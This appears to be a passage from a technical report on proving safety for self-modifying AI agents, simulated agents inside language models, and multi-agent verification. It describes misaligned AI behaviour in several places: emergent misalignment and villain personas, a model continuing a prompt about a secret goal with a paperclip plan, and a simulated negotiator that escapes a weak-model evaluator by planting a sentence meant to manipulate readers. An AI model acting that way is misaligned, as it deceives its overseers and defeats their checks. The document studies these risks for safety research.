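This is the Löbian obstacle, and it also arises for agents that do not search for formal proofs. Game theorists and computer scientists often describe agents with logics in which □P means "the agent knows P" or "the agent believes P". These logics usually include the same three principles. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once the language allows self-referential sentences. In logics of knowledge, the inconsistency comes from the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Requiring that an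 agent never believes a contradiction is enough to cause it in logics of belief. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the problem. Since Löb's argument needs all three principles and a self-referential sentence, any logic that avoids it has to give up or restrict at least one of them.

### A weaker logic for each generation

Löb's theorem concerns what a logic can prove about its own soundness, so one way to avoid it is to give the child a different logic. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ contains everything in T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on.

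A creator that uses T₅ can approve a child that uses T₄, because T₅ has an axiom that justifies acting on proofs in T₄. That child can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can still act on its own proofs, but it can't approve a child that acts on proofs in T₀, so the line ends after five generations. Fallenstein and Soares start at T₇, which allows seven rewrites, and they call the solution unsatisfactory. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow more rewrites, but still a finite number.

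The ladder limits the number of generations in a family of agents but lets each agent have any number of children. If the software that runs the agents blocks any sixth generation of children, a creator with T₅ can approve the whole family. The logics are all at least as strong as ZFC, which is enough for almost all of mathematics, so the later agents lose little in practice. However, anyone who relies on the family has to trust T₅. Fallenstein and Soares note that the consistency of every logic in the ladder follows from ZFC plus the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC can't prove one exists.

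### The procrastination paradox

An agent can go wrong if, instead of using the ladder, we simply tell it that its successors' proofs are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that hardly depends on formal logic. An agent's goal is for someone or something to press a certain button, at any time. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step.

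The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. In both cases somebody eventually presses the button, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent always waits and nobody ever presses the button.

In the lease example, a helper that must send the company a draft lease, but has no deadline, could put it off forever in the same way. Each version's decision to wait relies on the next version being right.

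An agent that uses plain ZFC can't make this argument because it can't trust its next version's proofs, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Using a different logic at every step doesn't help if each one fully trusts the next. Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *The Procrastination Paradox* a theorem of Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite sequence of logics that all include arithmetic. If each logic proves that the next is sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, which satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, "somebody presses the button at some step" can be true because it happens at one of the extra steps, which are never reached in reality.

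The button story concerns a liveness property. Safety properties are easier to handle, because if one of an agent's descendants does something forbidden, it does so in a particular generation, and only finitely many acts of trust lead from the first agent to that generation. This difference allows unlimited generations, at least for safety.

### Unlimited generations for safety properties

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound logics in which each logic Tₙ proves that any theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true if it has the form "for every step t, ψ(t)", where a computer can check ψ(t) for any given t. "The AI has not destroyed the world by step t" can serve as ψ(t) if the environment is computable. Because the index n increases with each rewrite, an agent never runs out of logics and can justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a discounted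 sum of future rewards, if the rewards and discounts are computable fractions. The theorem about nonstandard models doesn't rule out this sequence because the proofs of truth cover only statements of this form. However, each successor must still use a different logic from its creator's.

Another of Fallenstein's methods, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation keep the same one. It adds to the logic a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. In outline, the new axioms state, for every formula P, that

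if T proves P(κ) and κ > 0, then P(κ − 1)

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that no harm will occur for κ generations, counting its own, and it wants to create a child with the same rule. The child will act only after proving that no harm will occur for κ generations, starting with its own. The new axiom lets the creator conclude that no harm will occur for κ − 1 generations, starting with the child's. If the creator can also show that its own step is harmless, it has proved safety for the required κ generations. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The child can approve a grandchild by the same argument.

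An outside observer can also see that the new axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is 3, then everything T proves is true when κ is 3, which is what the axioms mean when κ is 4. By induction they are true for every whole number, so no generation does harm.

This limits what the agents can conclude. T can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since that would restore full self-trust and Löb's theorem would apply again. Suppose another machine announces that it has proved Goldbach's conjecture in T. An agent using T can conclude only that if κ is greater than 0, the conjecture is true. To accept the conjecture outright, it has to see the proof. The designer also has to express the goal in terms of κ, which works for "no harm for κ generations" but not for a task that an agent may leave to an unknown later generation.

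Arguments about self-reference are easy to get wrong, and in 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar checked a version of this one using HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. Assuming that a large cardinal exists, they derived the principle "if P is provable, then P" for proofs in HOL4's logic without that assumption. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because they proved the principle in a stronger logic than the one it applies to. With an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions, they could also support a form of polymorphism intended for systems that replace themselves. Their work verifies the logical step, but the designer of a real agent would still need a formal goal and a model of the agent's environment.

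### Probabilities in place of proofs

Perhaps an agent could trust itself if it didn't insist on certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz considered a reasoner that assigns a probability Pr to every sentence, including sentences about Pr. They proved that some consistent assignment satisfies the following condition for all fractions a and b:

if a < Pr(P) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(P) < b") = 1

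The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any finite number of decimal places, but never of their exact values. This small imprecision is enough to prevent sentences such as "my probability is less than 1" from causing a contradiction. The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but gives no way to compute one. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox also affects this system, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it takes almost the same form there as in systems based on proofs.

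*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, computable in principle, that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language and refines them over time. The algorithm treats these probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper shows that this requirement has many consequences, including that the algorithm learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

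It also comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that its future self will assign a statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it now assigns the statement a probability of at least about 90%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this works because the present reasoner can access the later probabilities only with limited precision, whereas exact access would bring back the paradoxes.

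These results hold in the limit, which is a problem for safety. At any particular time, the algorithm may be wrong to trust its future self, and the theorems don't give a date after which it will stop making serious mistakes. A long run of good predictions doesn't make up for one forbidden action. The results also concern a reasoner's beliefs, while a creator has to trust what its successor will do, and a successor with excellent beliefs may still have different goals from its creator.

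### A proof for each successor when it arrives

A newer approach keeps proofs but changes what the agent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* considers a program that must decide either whether to take chocolate it is offered or whether to accept another program, whose code it is shown, as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to take the chocolate.

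In the obvious design, a program counts as good if every program in every chain that starts with it takes the chocolate. The agent accepts a successor Y if and only if T proves that Y is good. This agent can't approve a copy of itself. To show that the copy is good, T would have to prove, for every Y, that if T proves Y is good then Y is good. One possible Y always refuses chocolate, and for that Y the statement amounts to saying that T is consistent.

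Changing the definition of "good" fixes the problem. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and if, whenever it accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is also good under this definition. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so Gödel's method makes it legitimate. The repaired program accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is good in this sense.

T can easily prove that this program is good, because the program takes the chocolate and its code accepts only successors that T proves to be good. So the program accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts the original design and every successor that design accepted. *Working through a small tiling result* attributes the success to proving that each future successor will come with a proof when it arrives. The original design had to prove in advance that all such proofs would be right.

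T can no longer derive that every successor takes the chocolate, which is what the designer wanted. It shows only that there will be proofs. But a designer who believes that T is sound can infer this conclusion using the induction over descendants from the start of the report. The first program is good, so any successor it accepts comes with a proof of being good, and since T is sound, that successor is good. The same is true of each later successor. The designer gets a guarantee about every generation, although no program in the chain can prove it. So the Löbian obstacle limits what agents can prove about their descendants, and people outside the system may be able to prove more.

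The result is fragile, as *Working through a small tiling result* acknowledges. The repaired program rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof exists, although anyone who trusts T should accept that successor too. The result also requires a designer who can persuade the agent to settle for the new kind of goodness, or build it to do so. One commenter worried that the circular definition might have many solutions, and that programs built on different solutions would not accept each other. The commenter then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

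Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has returned to tiling since 2024, focusing on trust between an agent and its later selves. The agents in this work maximize expected utility, and the aim is to find conditions under which an agent sees nothing to gain from tampering with its later choices. One condition is that it correctly expects its later self to choose well. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this condition. If the agent's expectation is off by at most ε, the error doesn't grow as it carries through to the final result, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. This doesn't yet show that the agent will tile, which also requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over all the situations its self-modifications could bring about.

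### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Anyone who acts on a proof already believes that the logic is sound, although the logic can't prove this. Some critics conclude that the obstacle isn't real. They argue that an agent could hold the same belief outside its logic and apply it to any proof in that logic, including proofs by its successors.

The usual reply is that an agent acting on the belief that T is sound in effect reasons with a stronger theory, T plus an extra axiom. It can trust a child that uses T alone, but not one that also holds the extra belief, so it can't trust a copy of itself. If the belief is instead that "T together with this very belief is sound", the whole system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

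The critics answer that a child's beliefs are irrelevant as long as it produces only valid proofs in T. I think this is right if the child only hands its proofs to the creator and the creator does the acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. But the difficulty returns when a successor takes over its creator's work, because it then has to act for itself and approve its own successors.

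Another objection is that engineers routinely verify programs without running into Löb's theorem. One could require a proof of safety for every proposed change to an agent's decision-making code. This would rule out safe changes that have no proof, but that seems a minor loss. Defenders of the tiling research reply that their work starts from this proposal. The difficulty they study arises when a successor will itself accept changes because it has found proofs, since the creator must then show that those proofs can be trusted. They add that a system that rewrites itself a billion times needs far more confidence in each rewrite than ordinary reasoning provides.

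Both sides are partly right, because whether the obstacle appears depends on the property being proved. It appears when a child is safe only if its own judgements are correct, as with the rule "do not harm people". The seL4 kernel doesn't decide what to do by looking for proofs, so its verifiers never had to show that its proofs would be true. The folder rule doesn't depend on an agent's reasoning either.

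A designer might also avoid the obstacle by keeping one level of the system fixed. People could verify this level once, using as strong a logic as they like, and everything beneath it could still change. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has a fixed level, since its agents can't modify the procedure that maintains the archive and selects which of them to rewrite. In the design with a suggester and a verifier, the suggester could grow more capable without limit, but every later version would still have to submit its actions to the original verifier, so no agent would ever have to approve a new verifier.

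Schmidhuber objected that fixed levels are inefficient. He wrote that earlier designs with an unmodifiable proof searcher carry constant slowdowns, typically far greater than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that they can never remove. This argues strongly against fixing the search for proofs, but only weakly against fixing just the checker, because checking a proof is quick. Fallenstein and Soares raise the more serious problem that a self-improving system may eventually switch to a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers, in which no single part plays the role of the original agent. A fixed verifier gives no protection against a successor that runs on a machine the verifier doesn't control.

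## Agents simulated inside a predictive model

In the lease example, the predictor gives a language model the correspondence so far, and the landlord's negotiator appears in the text the model generates next, without anyone having written a program for the negotiator.

### Simulators and simulacra

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) compares such a model to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves but don't share the person's goals. In the same way, the model (the simulator) governs how a text continues without sharing the goals of the characters in it (the simulacra).

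In this comparison, the text is what changes from step to step, and the model is the rule for extending it. The comparison doesn't mean that the model contains a miniature Earth and computes its future.

janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. One model can therefore play both sides of the lease negotiation, and will write the losing side's last email as readily as the winner's. Simulated agents are also short-lived. When the scene changes they disappear, and nothing in the training of a pure predictor gives it a reason to keep them going.

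Training by prediction also doesn't reward the model for making the world more predictable. It scores the model on existing text, one token at a time, so the effects of the model's output on the world can't change the score. This argument covers only training by prediction. Companies usually train their assistants further by sampling responses and reinforcing the good ones, and a model trained that way may no longer behave like a pure predictor.

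### Why a predictor may model agents nobody asked for

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a language model's training data to the pictures from a camera. The text records a world that the model has no direct access to, and predicting the text well depends on what is happening in that world. To continue an email well, the model has to represent something about who wrote it and what the writer was trying to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could represent only the writer, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect it to model the people producing the text and their immediate surroundings in the most detail.

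The user chooses the prompt, and the model infers from it who or what produced the text. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been human grandmasters, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose that AIs write one document in a thousand, and that work of a certain quality appears in one in ten of their documents but only one in a million human ones. For a document of that quality, the odds of an AI author are

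(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 100 to 1

A good predictor would continue the document as an AI would, even if the prompt never mentioned AI. In the lease example, if the landlord's side has been answering forty-page drafts within seconds, the predictor will probably simulate an AI negotiator.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about requests for work beyond human ability. Someone might prompt a model with the title of a complete solution to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), dated a year from now. Because humans are unlikely to produce one so soon, the model might predict that a malign superintelligence wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and then imitate that AI's writing. This could happen even if the training data contains no text from such an AI. The model needn't be superintelligent either, since even a human researcher who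 tried hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write could mislead people.

This danger depends on the model actually inferring the source. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of early 2023 mostly didn't predict the future, and that when given a future date, they wrote what somebody today might write under it. Their one example of a model naming an AI author without being asked to is also weak evidence. GPT-3.5 attributed an article it had written about AI to "an AI writer", but as they point out, its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

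### Characters found inside language models

Researchers have since looked for simulacra in the models themselves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Sam Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an AI assistant as one of many characters that a model learns to simulate, and say that later training refines this character. (Sam Marks, of the AI company Anthropic, is not the Luke Marks whose argument comes later.) In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the stock goal of dangerous AIs in thought experiments. Its training as an assistant seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal. More likely, the model filled in what an AI with a secret would want, based on stories in its training data.

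In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped such characters in three open models. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor and jester, and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it produces text. They averaged the activations for each role into a vector, and found that between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The most important dimension ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the reviewers' end. Pushing the activations away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities.

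Lu and colleagues also found that models drift from the assistant persona even when nobody is trying to make them. This often happened in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings, and harmful or bizarre replies were more likely the further the model had drifted. This is better evidence that models simulate characters nobody requested than the article by "an AI writer", because Lu and colleagues could measure the change inside the model. However, their persona dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses.

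Research on emergent misalignment gives similar evidence. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links this to directions in the model's activations that represent misaligned characters. One of them, a "toxic persona", can be used to steer a model towards or away from misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single directions in models that had behaved well, and the models gave misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with these directions, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

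*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a villain persona before any misalignment training and compares it with random controls of matching size. The persona seems to exist before fine-tuning, which then brings it out. This addresses the objection that a persona found in a misaligned model is just a description of its misbehaviour.

Such characters may not believe what they say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. On their scale, false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested it on errors that each figure would have believed. These errors scored only 0.05 higher than before, and the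 model stood by them 14% of the time when challenged. After training that caused emergent misalignment, falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities scored 0.28 higher, and the model stood by false claims 56% of the time. An ordinary role thus seems to change what the model writes much more than what it represents as true, although Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track plausibility instead of belief.

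These experiments test traits, tone and beliefs. Showing that a simulated agent has a goal of its own would take more evidence. If the negotiator had such a goal, it would find another way to reach it when someone blocked its usual tactic. Researchers would also need to find the goal in the activations and show that changing it there changes which tactics the negotiator tries, even in conversations that never mention the goal.

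An assistant connected to tools pursues tasks, so in that sense a character in a text can already be an agent. It is less clear whether anything behind the character also has aims. Sam Marks and colleagues contrast two views, one in which the model is an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons, and another in which it is more like an operating system that the assistant runs on. Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains how assistants behave in terms of the simulated character. The company is confident that the character explains an important part of this behavior, but less sure that it explains all of it.

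### Safety through a whole hierarchy of simulacra

The case that Luke Marks made against formal proof, in his 2023 post and his later paper, runs as follows:

simulating an agent is a way of creating one

a simulated agent may simulate other agents, and these may do the same

so a simulator is safe only if every agent in the hierarchy is safe

by the Löbian obstacle, nobody can prove this by inspecting the agents' designs

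He expects competition inside the hierarchy as well. Since more computation helps with almost any goal, a simulacrum might try to take some of the simulator's capacity from the others, which he calls "complexity theft". The abstract of his paper states that a proof by inspection of design is impossible, while the paper itself says only that it might be. (The assessment of the four steps that follows is this report's own analysis.)

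Simulating an agent does amount to creating it if the simulation runs the agent's program exactly and passes its outputs on to the world. In practice either condition can fail. A predictor might represent the landlord's negotiator by a rule such as "refuses the first two offers, accepts the third if it is above £40 a square foot". The rule could be accurate, yet it has no goals and can't come up with a new tactic. A detailed simulation whose output goes into a locked file isn't equivalent to an agent with an email account either. (For anyone who worries about the simulacrum's own welfare, as Yudkowsky did when he proposed nonperson predicates, the locked file makes no difference.)

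Nested simulation is plausible, and people do it constantly. For example, a negotiator in a story may wonder what the tenant thinks the landlord will do. But all the levels run on one machine and share its computation. Marks expects the number of simulacra to grow exponentially, which could happen only if each one used correspondingly less computation and was therefore cruder.

A simulator is safe if all its simulacra are safe, but it can also be safe when some of them aren't. A story can contain a villain who plans a murder without harming the reader. The villain's plans are dangerous only if they can be carried out outside the story, for instance by a person who follows them or a program that executes them. In the discussion under his post, Marks allowed an exception, suggesting that programs below some level of complexity might be too simple to be dangerous. Only the simulacra above that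 level would then need checking.

The last step is the weakest. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop a creator whose logic is stronger than its child's, and it doesn't stop direct proofs about what a child can do, such as the proof of the folder rule. More importantly, Marks's argument is about a child that acts only after proving that its action achieves the goal. Characters in a language model don't do this. The landlord's negotiator refuses an offer because a refusal is a likely continuation of the text, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly bear on whether the negotiator is safe. The theorem could become relevant if a very capable model simulated an agent that actually searched for proofs, but such a simulacrum would be unusual.

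### No separate code to inspect

A simulacrum has no program of its own and no definite moment when it starts running, which is a more serious difficulty for Marks's project. (This is also the report's own analysis.) The induction over descendants requires pairs of agents in which one creates the other, and software can enforce the folder rule only because every new agent has to be started through that software.

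A simulacrum makes no such request. The prompt also doesn't determine which character will appear. Because the model picks its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce an honest negotiator in one run and a swindler in the next. There may not even be a definite number of simulacra present. A letter written by a lawyer for a client might involve one character or two, and its author may be imitating a third.

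One can still prove things about the simulator as a whole, such as that it never outputs a certain string for a certain range of prompts. A theorem about every simulacrum would need a definition that picks out simulacra from weights and text. The persona vectors of Lu and colleagues come closest to such a definition, but they are averages over many responses. A vector that represents negotiators in general doesn't show what a particular negotiator will do next, and two characters with opposite goals might have very similar vectors if they talk alike.

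### Approximations in place of full simulations

One commenter on Marks's 2023 post thought the whole approach was too clever. The commenter wrote that a reasoner handles a system more complex than itself by finding some regularities and trusting them a little. An AI predicting its successor's behavior would use approximations, because a perfect simulation takes too many resources. Predicting the successor would therefore be quite different from creating it.

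Marks replied that agents would appear without anyone deciding to simulate them, because agents are useful for solving prediction problems and a product like ChatGPT makes millions of predictions. He added that even an approximate agent could have its preferences satisfied in the real world. For example, even a rough guess at what a manipulative negotiator would write could deceive the reader.

The reply is right that a crude imitation can do harm, but that doesn't show that simulating an agent amounts to creating it. An approximation may keep the negotiator's manner but lose the long-term plan behind it, or keep the plan but lose the restraint. A proof that the original is safe therefore doesn't establish that the copy is, or vice versa. Researchers would have to measure how much of an agent's goal survives in an approximation.

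### Partial Simulation Extrapolation

Marks's own proposal also relies on approximations. He starts from how people choose birthday presents. They briefly imagine a friend opening the parcel, and this crude, harmless simulation gives them useful information about the real friend. Partial Simulation Extrapolation applies the idea to AI by running each prompt on a weak simulator before giving it to a strong one.

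Let P be the weak simulator and S the strong one, each with a limit on the complexity of what it can simulate. Let p be the user's prompt, and let c be a condition, added to every prompt, that describes which states of the world the simulacra should prefer. The procedure is:

run P on p + c, which gives a transcript t

have an evaluator E, itself a simulacrum run by P, read t and return 1 or 0

if E returns 1, run S on p + c

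if E returns 0, stop

Neither the prompt nor the evaluator has to be trustworthy, because P is supposed to be too weak to simulate anything dangerous. Marks suggested using a simulator as complex as GPT-4 for P, because GPT-4 appeared safe in practice.

Suppose p is a request for the next ten emails between the tenant and a landlord's negotiator who hates to lose, and c is the added statement that every character wants an agreement that both companies would still accept if they knew everything. If the negotiator in the emails P writes threatens to publish the tenant's private accounts, E returns 0 and S never receives the prompt. If the negotiator only bargains hard, E returns 1.

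S then runs the same prompt and writes a more perceptive negotiator, who notices that the tenant's replies are oddly uniform and guesses that a program is collecting the emails. In the seventh email, the negotiator includes a sentence meant for whoever reads the output. P's negotiator was not perceptive enough to guess this, so E had nothing to object to. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company makes its decisions by simulating interviews with Bill Gates, and the simulated Gates works out from the questions what his answers are for.

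The procedure can also reject a simulation that the company has good reason to want. P's negotiator may invent a rival bidder, as real negotiators do, and E may classify this as a violation of c. In the terms used for checkers, Partial Simulation Extrapolation is neither sound nor complete.

Marks names two ways it might go wrong. First, E may be a weak evaluator, because a simulator can't necessarily simplify a complex agent and keep the features that matter. E would then judge a version of the agent that lacks those features. Second, an agent may look ordinary up to some threshold of complexity and then behave very differently, for example once it can improve itself. Marks mentions grokking, in which a neural network that seems only to have memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones. He doesn't think this is strong evidence for such sudden changes, because researchers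 who looked inside such a network found that it had been learning the general method gradually.

A single transcript from P can also miss the problem, because the negotiator may turn nasty only in some runs. If it does so in 1% of P's runs, one trial will miss it 99 times out of 100. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 clean runs in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and the result would still apply only to P, not to S.

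Experiments could test whether P's behaviour predicts that of S. Researchers could take models of increasing size from one family and give them the same prompts, chosen to bring out agents with goals. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, they would run the procedure with the smaller model as P, then run the larger one in a sandbox regardless of the verdict. The main measurements would be how often the larger model misbehaves after a verdict of 1 and how fast this rate grows with the gap in size. Some of the prompts would have to come from people trying to defeat the evaluator.

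The results of Sturgeon and colleagues hint that the prediction may be poor. After training meant to cause emergent misalignment, Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers less often than the much smaller Qwen 3 8B (6% of the time against 10%). Yet its scores for falsehoods about atrocities moved almost twice as far towards "true", by 0.28 against 0.15. Someone comparing only the answers would have concluded that the larger model had changed less. But the two models come from different companies, so size may not be the reason.

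### Limits on fidelity, running time and depth

One can restrict simulacra instead of trying to judge them. Marks lists three things to vary: a simulation's fidelity, its "fragmentation" (running only parts of an agent), and its "time-to-live", measured in real time. In his 2023 post, he also asked whether one could limit the depth of the hierarchy.

Running time is the easiest to limit, because the software that calls the model can stop after a fixed number of tokens. Marks points out that a short enough limit prevents a simulator from running programs it could run in principle. The limit also has to cover saved text, because if the predictor stores the correspondence and reloads it the next day, the negotiator continues where it stopped. A time limit doesn't prevent harm that happens quickly, since a damaging email may be only a sentence long.

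Fidelity is harder to control. A language model has no setting for it, and the obvious substitute is to use a smaller model, which makes every prediction worse. Developers also don't choose what the model simulates in the most detail. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, that will be the people who produce the text, so a general cut in quality might make the simulation of the landlord's office less accurate long before it affects the simulated negotiator.

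Fragmentation looks more promising for tasks like the lease. If the company only wants to know the lowest rent the landlord would accept, it could ask the model for that number instead of the negotiator's emails, and have software reject any answer that isn't a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Each answer then carries at most ten bits of information, which leaves little room for persuasion. The number may still be wrong, even deliberately, and the company could lose money by trusting it. This method also restricts only the simulator's output, so the model may still simulate the negotiator in full detail while producing its answer.

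A limit on depth follows partly from a limit on computation. Suppose that faithfully simulating one step of an agent takes at least k steps of whatever runs the simulation. One step of an agent d levels down then costs at least kᵈ steps of the real machine. If the machine performs T steps in all, then

d ≤ log T / log k

With k = 10 and T = 10¹⁵, the hierarchy can have at most 15 levels, and an agent at the bottom gets a single step. Marks's hierarchies of arbitrary depth are therefore impossible with a fixed amount of computation if the simulations are faithful. The bound doesn't apply to crude simulations, which can add a level with a few words, as in "she thinks that he thinks that she is bluffing."

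Software can enforce a smaller limit if each level of simulation requires a new run of the model, as when the predictor calls the model to play the negotiator and the negotiator calls it again to play the tenant. The software could count these calls and refuse the fourth. But it can't count a level that involves no call, as when the negotiator works out the tenant's reply within a single run.

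## Any number of agents of a few known types

The company in the lease example could decide in advance that its agents may start only two kinds of helper, one that collects rents and one that edits the draft lease, each running a fixed program that people have read. Nobody would know how many helpers there would be, since each could start more. A proof would then have to cover infinitely many possible systems, but all of them would be made up of copies of the same few programs. Computer scientists call this problem parameterised verification, because the number of agents is a parameter that can take any value.

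### Model checking

Model checking proves a property of a single finite system by searching all its states. The checker treats the system as a graph in which each node is a possible state of the whole system and each arrow is a step. To prove that two helpers never edit the draft at once, it follows every arrow from the starting state and looks for a state in which two are editing. The property holds if there is no such state; otherwise, the path to that state is a counterexample that shows engineers how the fault arises.

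Temporal logic can express more complicated properties. AG(p) means that p is true at every point of every run, and AF(p) means that p becomes true at some point in every run, so

AG(request → AF(reply))

means that every request eventually gets a reply. For CTL, the logic this formula belongs to, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the graph and the length of the formula, as Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, explains.

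The graph can be enormous. If a helper has three states, n helpers have up to 3ⁿ joint states, which is about 3.5 billion for twenty helpers. A language model has far more states, since a memory of only a thousand tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can have about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ different contents. The practical alternative is to leave the model's memory out of the graph and assume that the model can take any action the surrounding software permits. A safety property that holds for every sequence of actions then holds whatever the model writes, but the proof can't rely on any good judgement the model may have.

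### No general method for every number of agents

A company could check its system with one, two and three helpers, find no fault, and still miss one that appears only with fifty. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) shows that no algorithm can decide for every family of systems whether a property holds at all sizes, even if each system in the family is finite and a model checker can check it individually.

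The halting problem is again the reason, since the system with n agents could run a program M for n steps and raise an alarm if M has halted by then.

In that example the agents have to know n. But the problem often remains even when every agent runs the same small program regardless of how many others there are. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes why. In the usual proof, the agents simulate a two-counter machine, which has only a finite program and two counters but can compute anything a Turing machine can. One agent, the controller, runs the program. The other n agents store the counters, for instance by having as many agents in a "marked" state as the counter's value. None of them can store a large number alone, but together they can store any value up to n, which is enough to simulate n steps.

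The controller also has to detect when a counter is zero, meaning that no agent is in the marked state. Whether this is possible depends on how the agents communicate, and most of the research consists of finding forms of communication that are useful but too weak for the simulation.

### Cutoffs

Sometimes a model checker can prove a property for systems of every size by checking only a few small ones. This works when the property has a cutoff, which is a number c such that if the property holds for every system with up to c agents, it also holds for every larger system.

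Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs for agents arranged in a ring that pass a token to their neighbour in one direction. (A token here is a permit, such as permission to edit the lease, and has nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.) All the agents run the same finite program, and whoever has the token must eventually pass it on. The cutoff depends on how many agents the property mentions:

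- 2 for properties of each agent alone, such as "an agent that wants to edit eventually does"
- 3 for properties of two neighbours
- 4 for properties of any two agents, such as "they never edit at the same time"
- 5 for properties of two neighbours and any other agent

The proof of the third case shows why the numbers are so small. A ring looks the same from every position, so either of the two agents can be treated as agent 0. The other is next to it on either side or further away. If it is further away, two stretches of ring separate the pair, and the property doesn't involve the agents in them. A stretch of fifty agents behaves from outside like a single agent, because the token goes in at one end and some time later comes out at the other. Everything that can happen to such a pair in a larger ring can therefore happen in a ring of four, with the two agents of interest and one agent in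 each gap. Adjacent pairs also behave the same way in a ring of four as in larger rings.

A long stretch of agents takes more steps to pass on the token than a short one, so the result excludes properties that refer to the very next step. A more serious restriction is that the token must carry no information. Namjoshi proves that even one bit, which agents can read and change, makes the problem undecidable. A stretch of fifty agents can then change the bit in ways that a single agent can't, and the ring can simulate a general computer. Emerson and Kahlon later found cutoffs for rings in which agents can change the token's value only a bounded number of times, which is enough for some leader-election protocols.

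Cutoffs also exist for agents that watch one another instead of passing a token. Suppose an agent may take certain steps only if at least one other agent is in a given state. Bloem and colleagues report a cutoff of q + 2 for a program with q states, so checking seven helpers is enough for a program with five states. If the steps instead require all the other agents to be in given states, the cutoff is 2q + 1 under some further restrictions. There is no general decision procedure for systems that use both kinds of condition.

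### A token shared by agents that create agents

A ring has a fixed size in each run, whereas the company's helpers start new helpers while they work. Suppose that idle helpers may start other idle helpers, that there is a single token, and that a helper must take it before editing the lease and returns it afterwards. To describe the whole system at any moment, we only need three numbers:

(idle helpers, free tokens, writing helpers)

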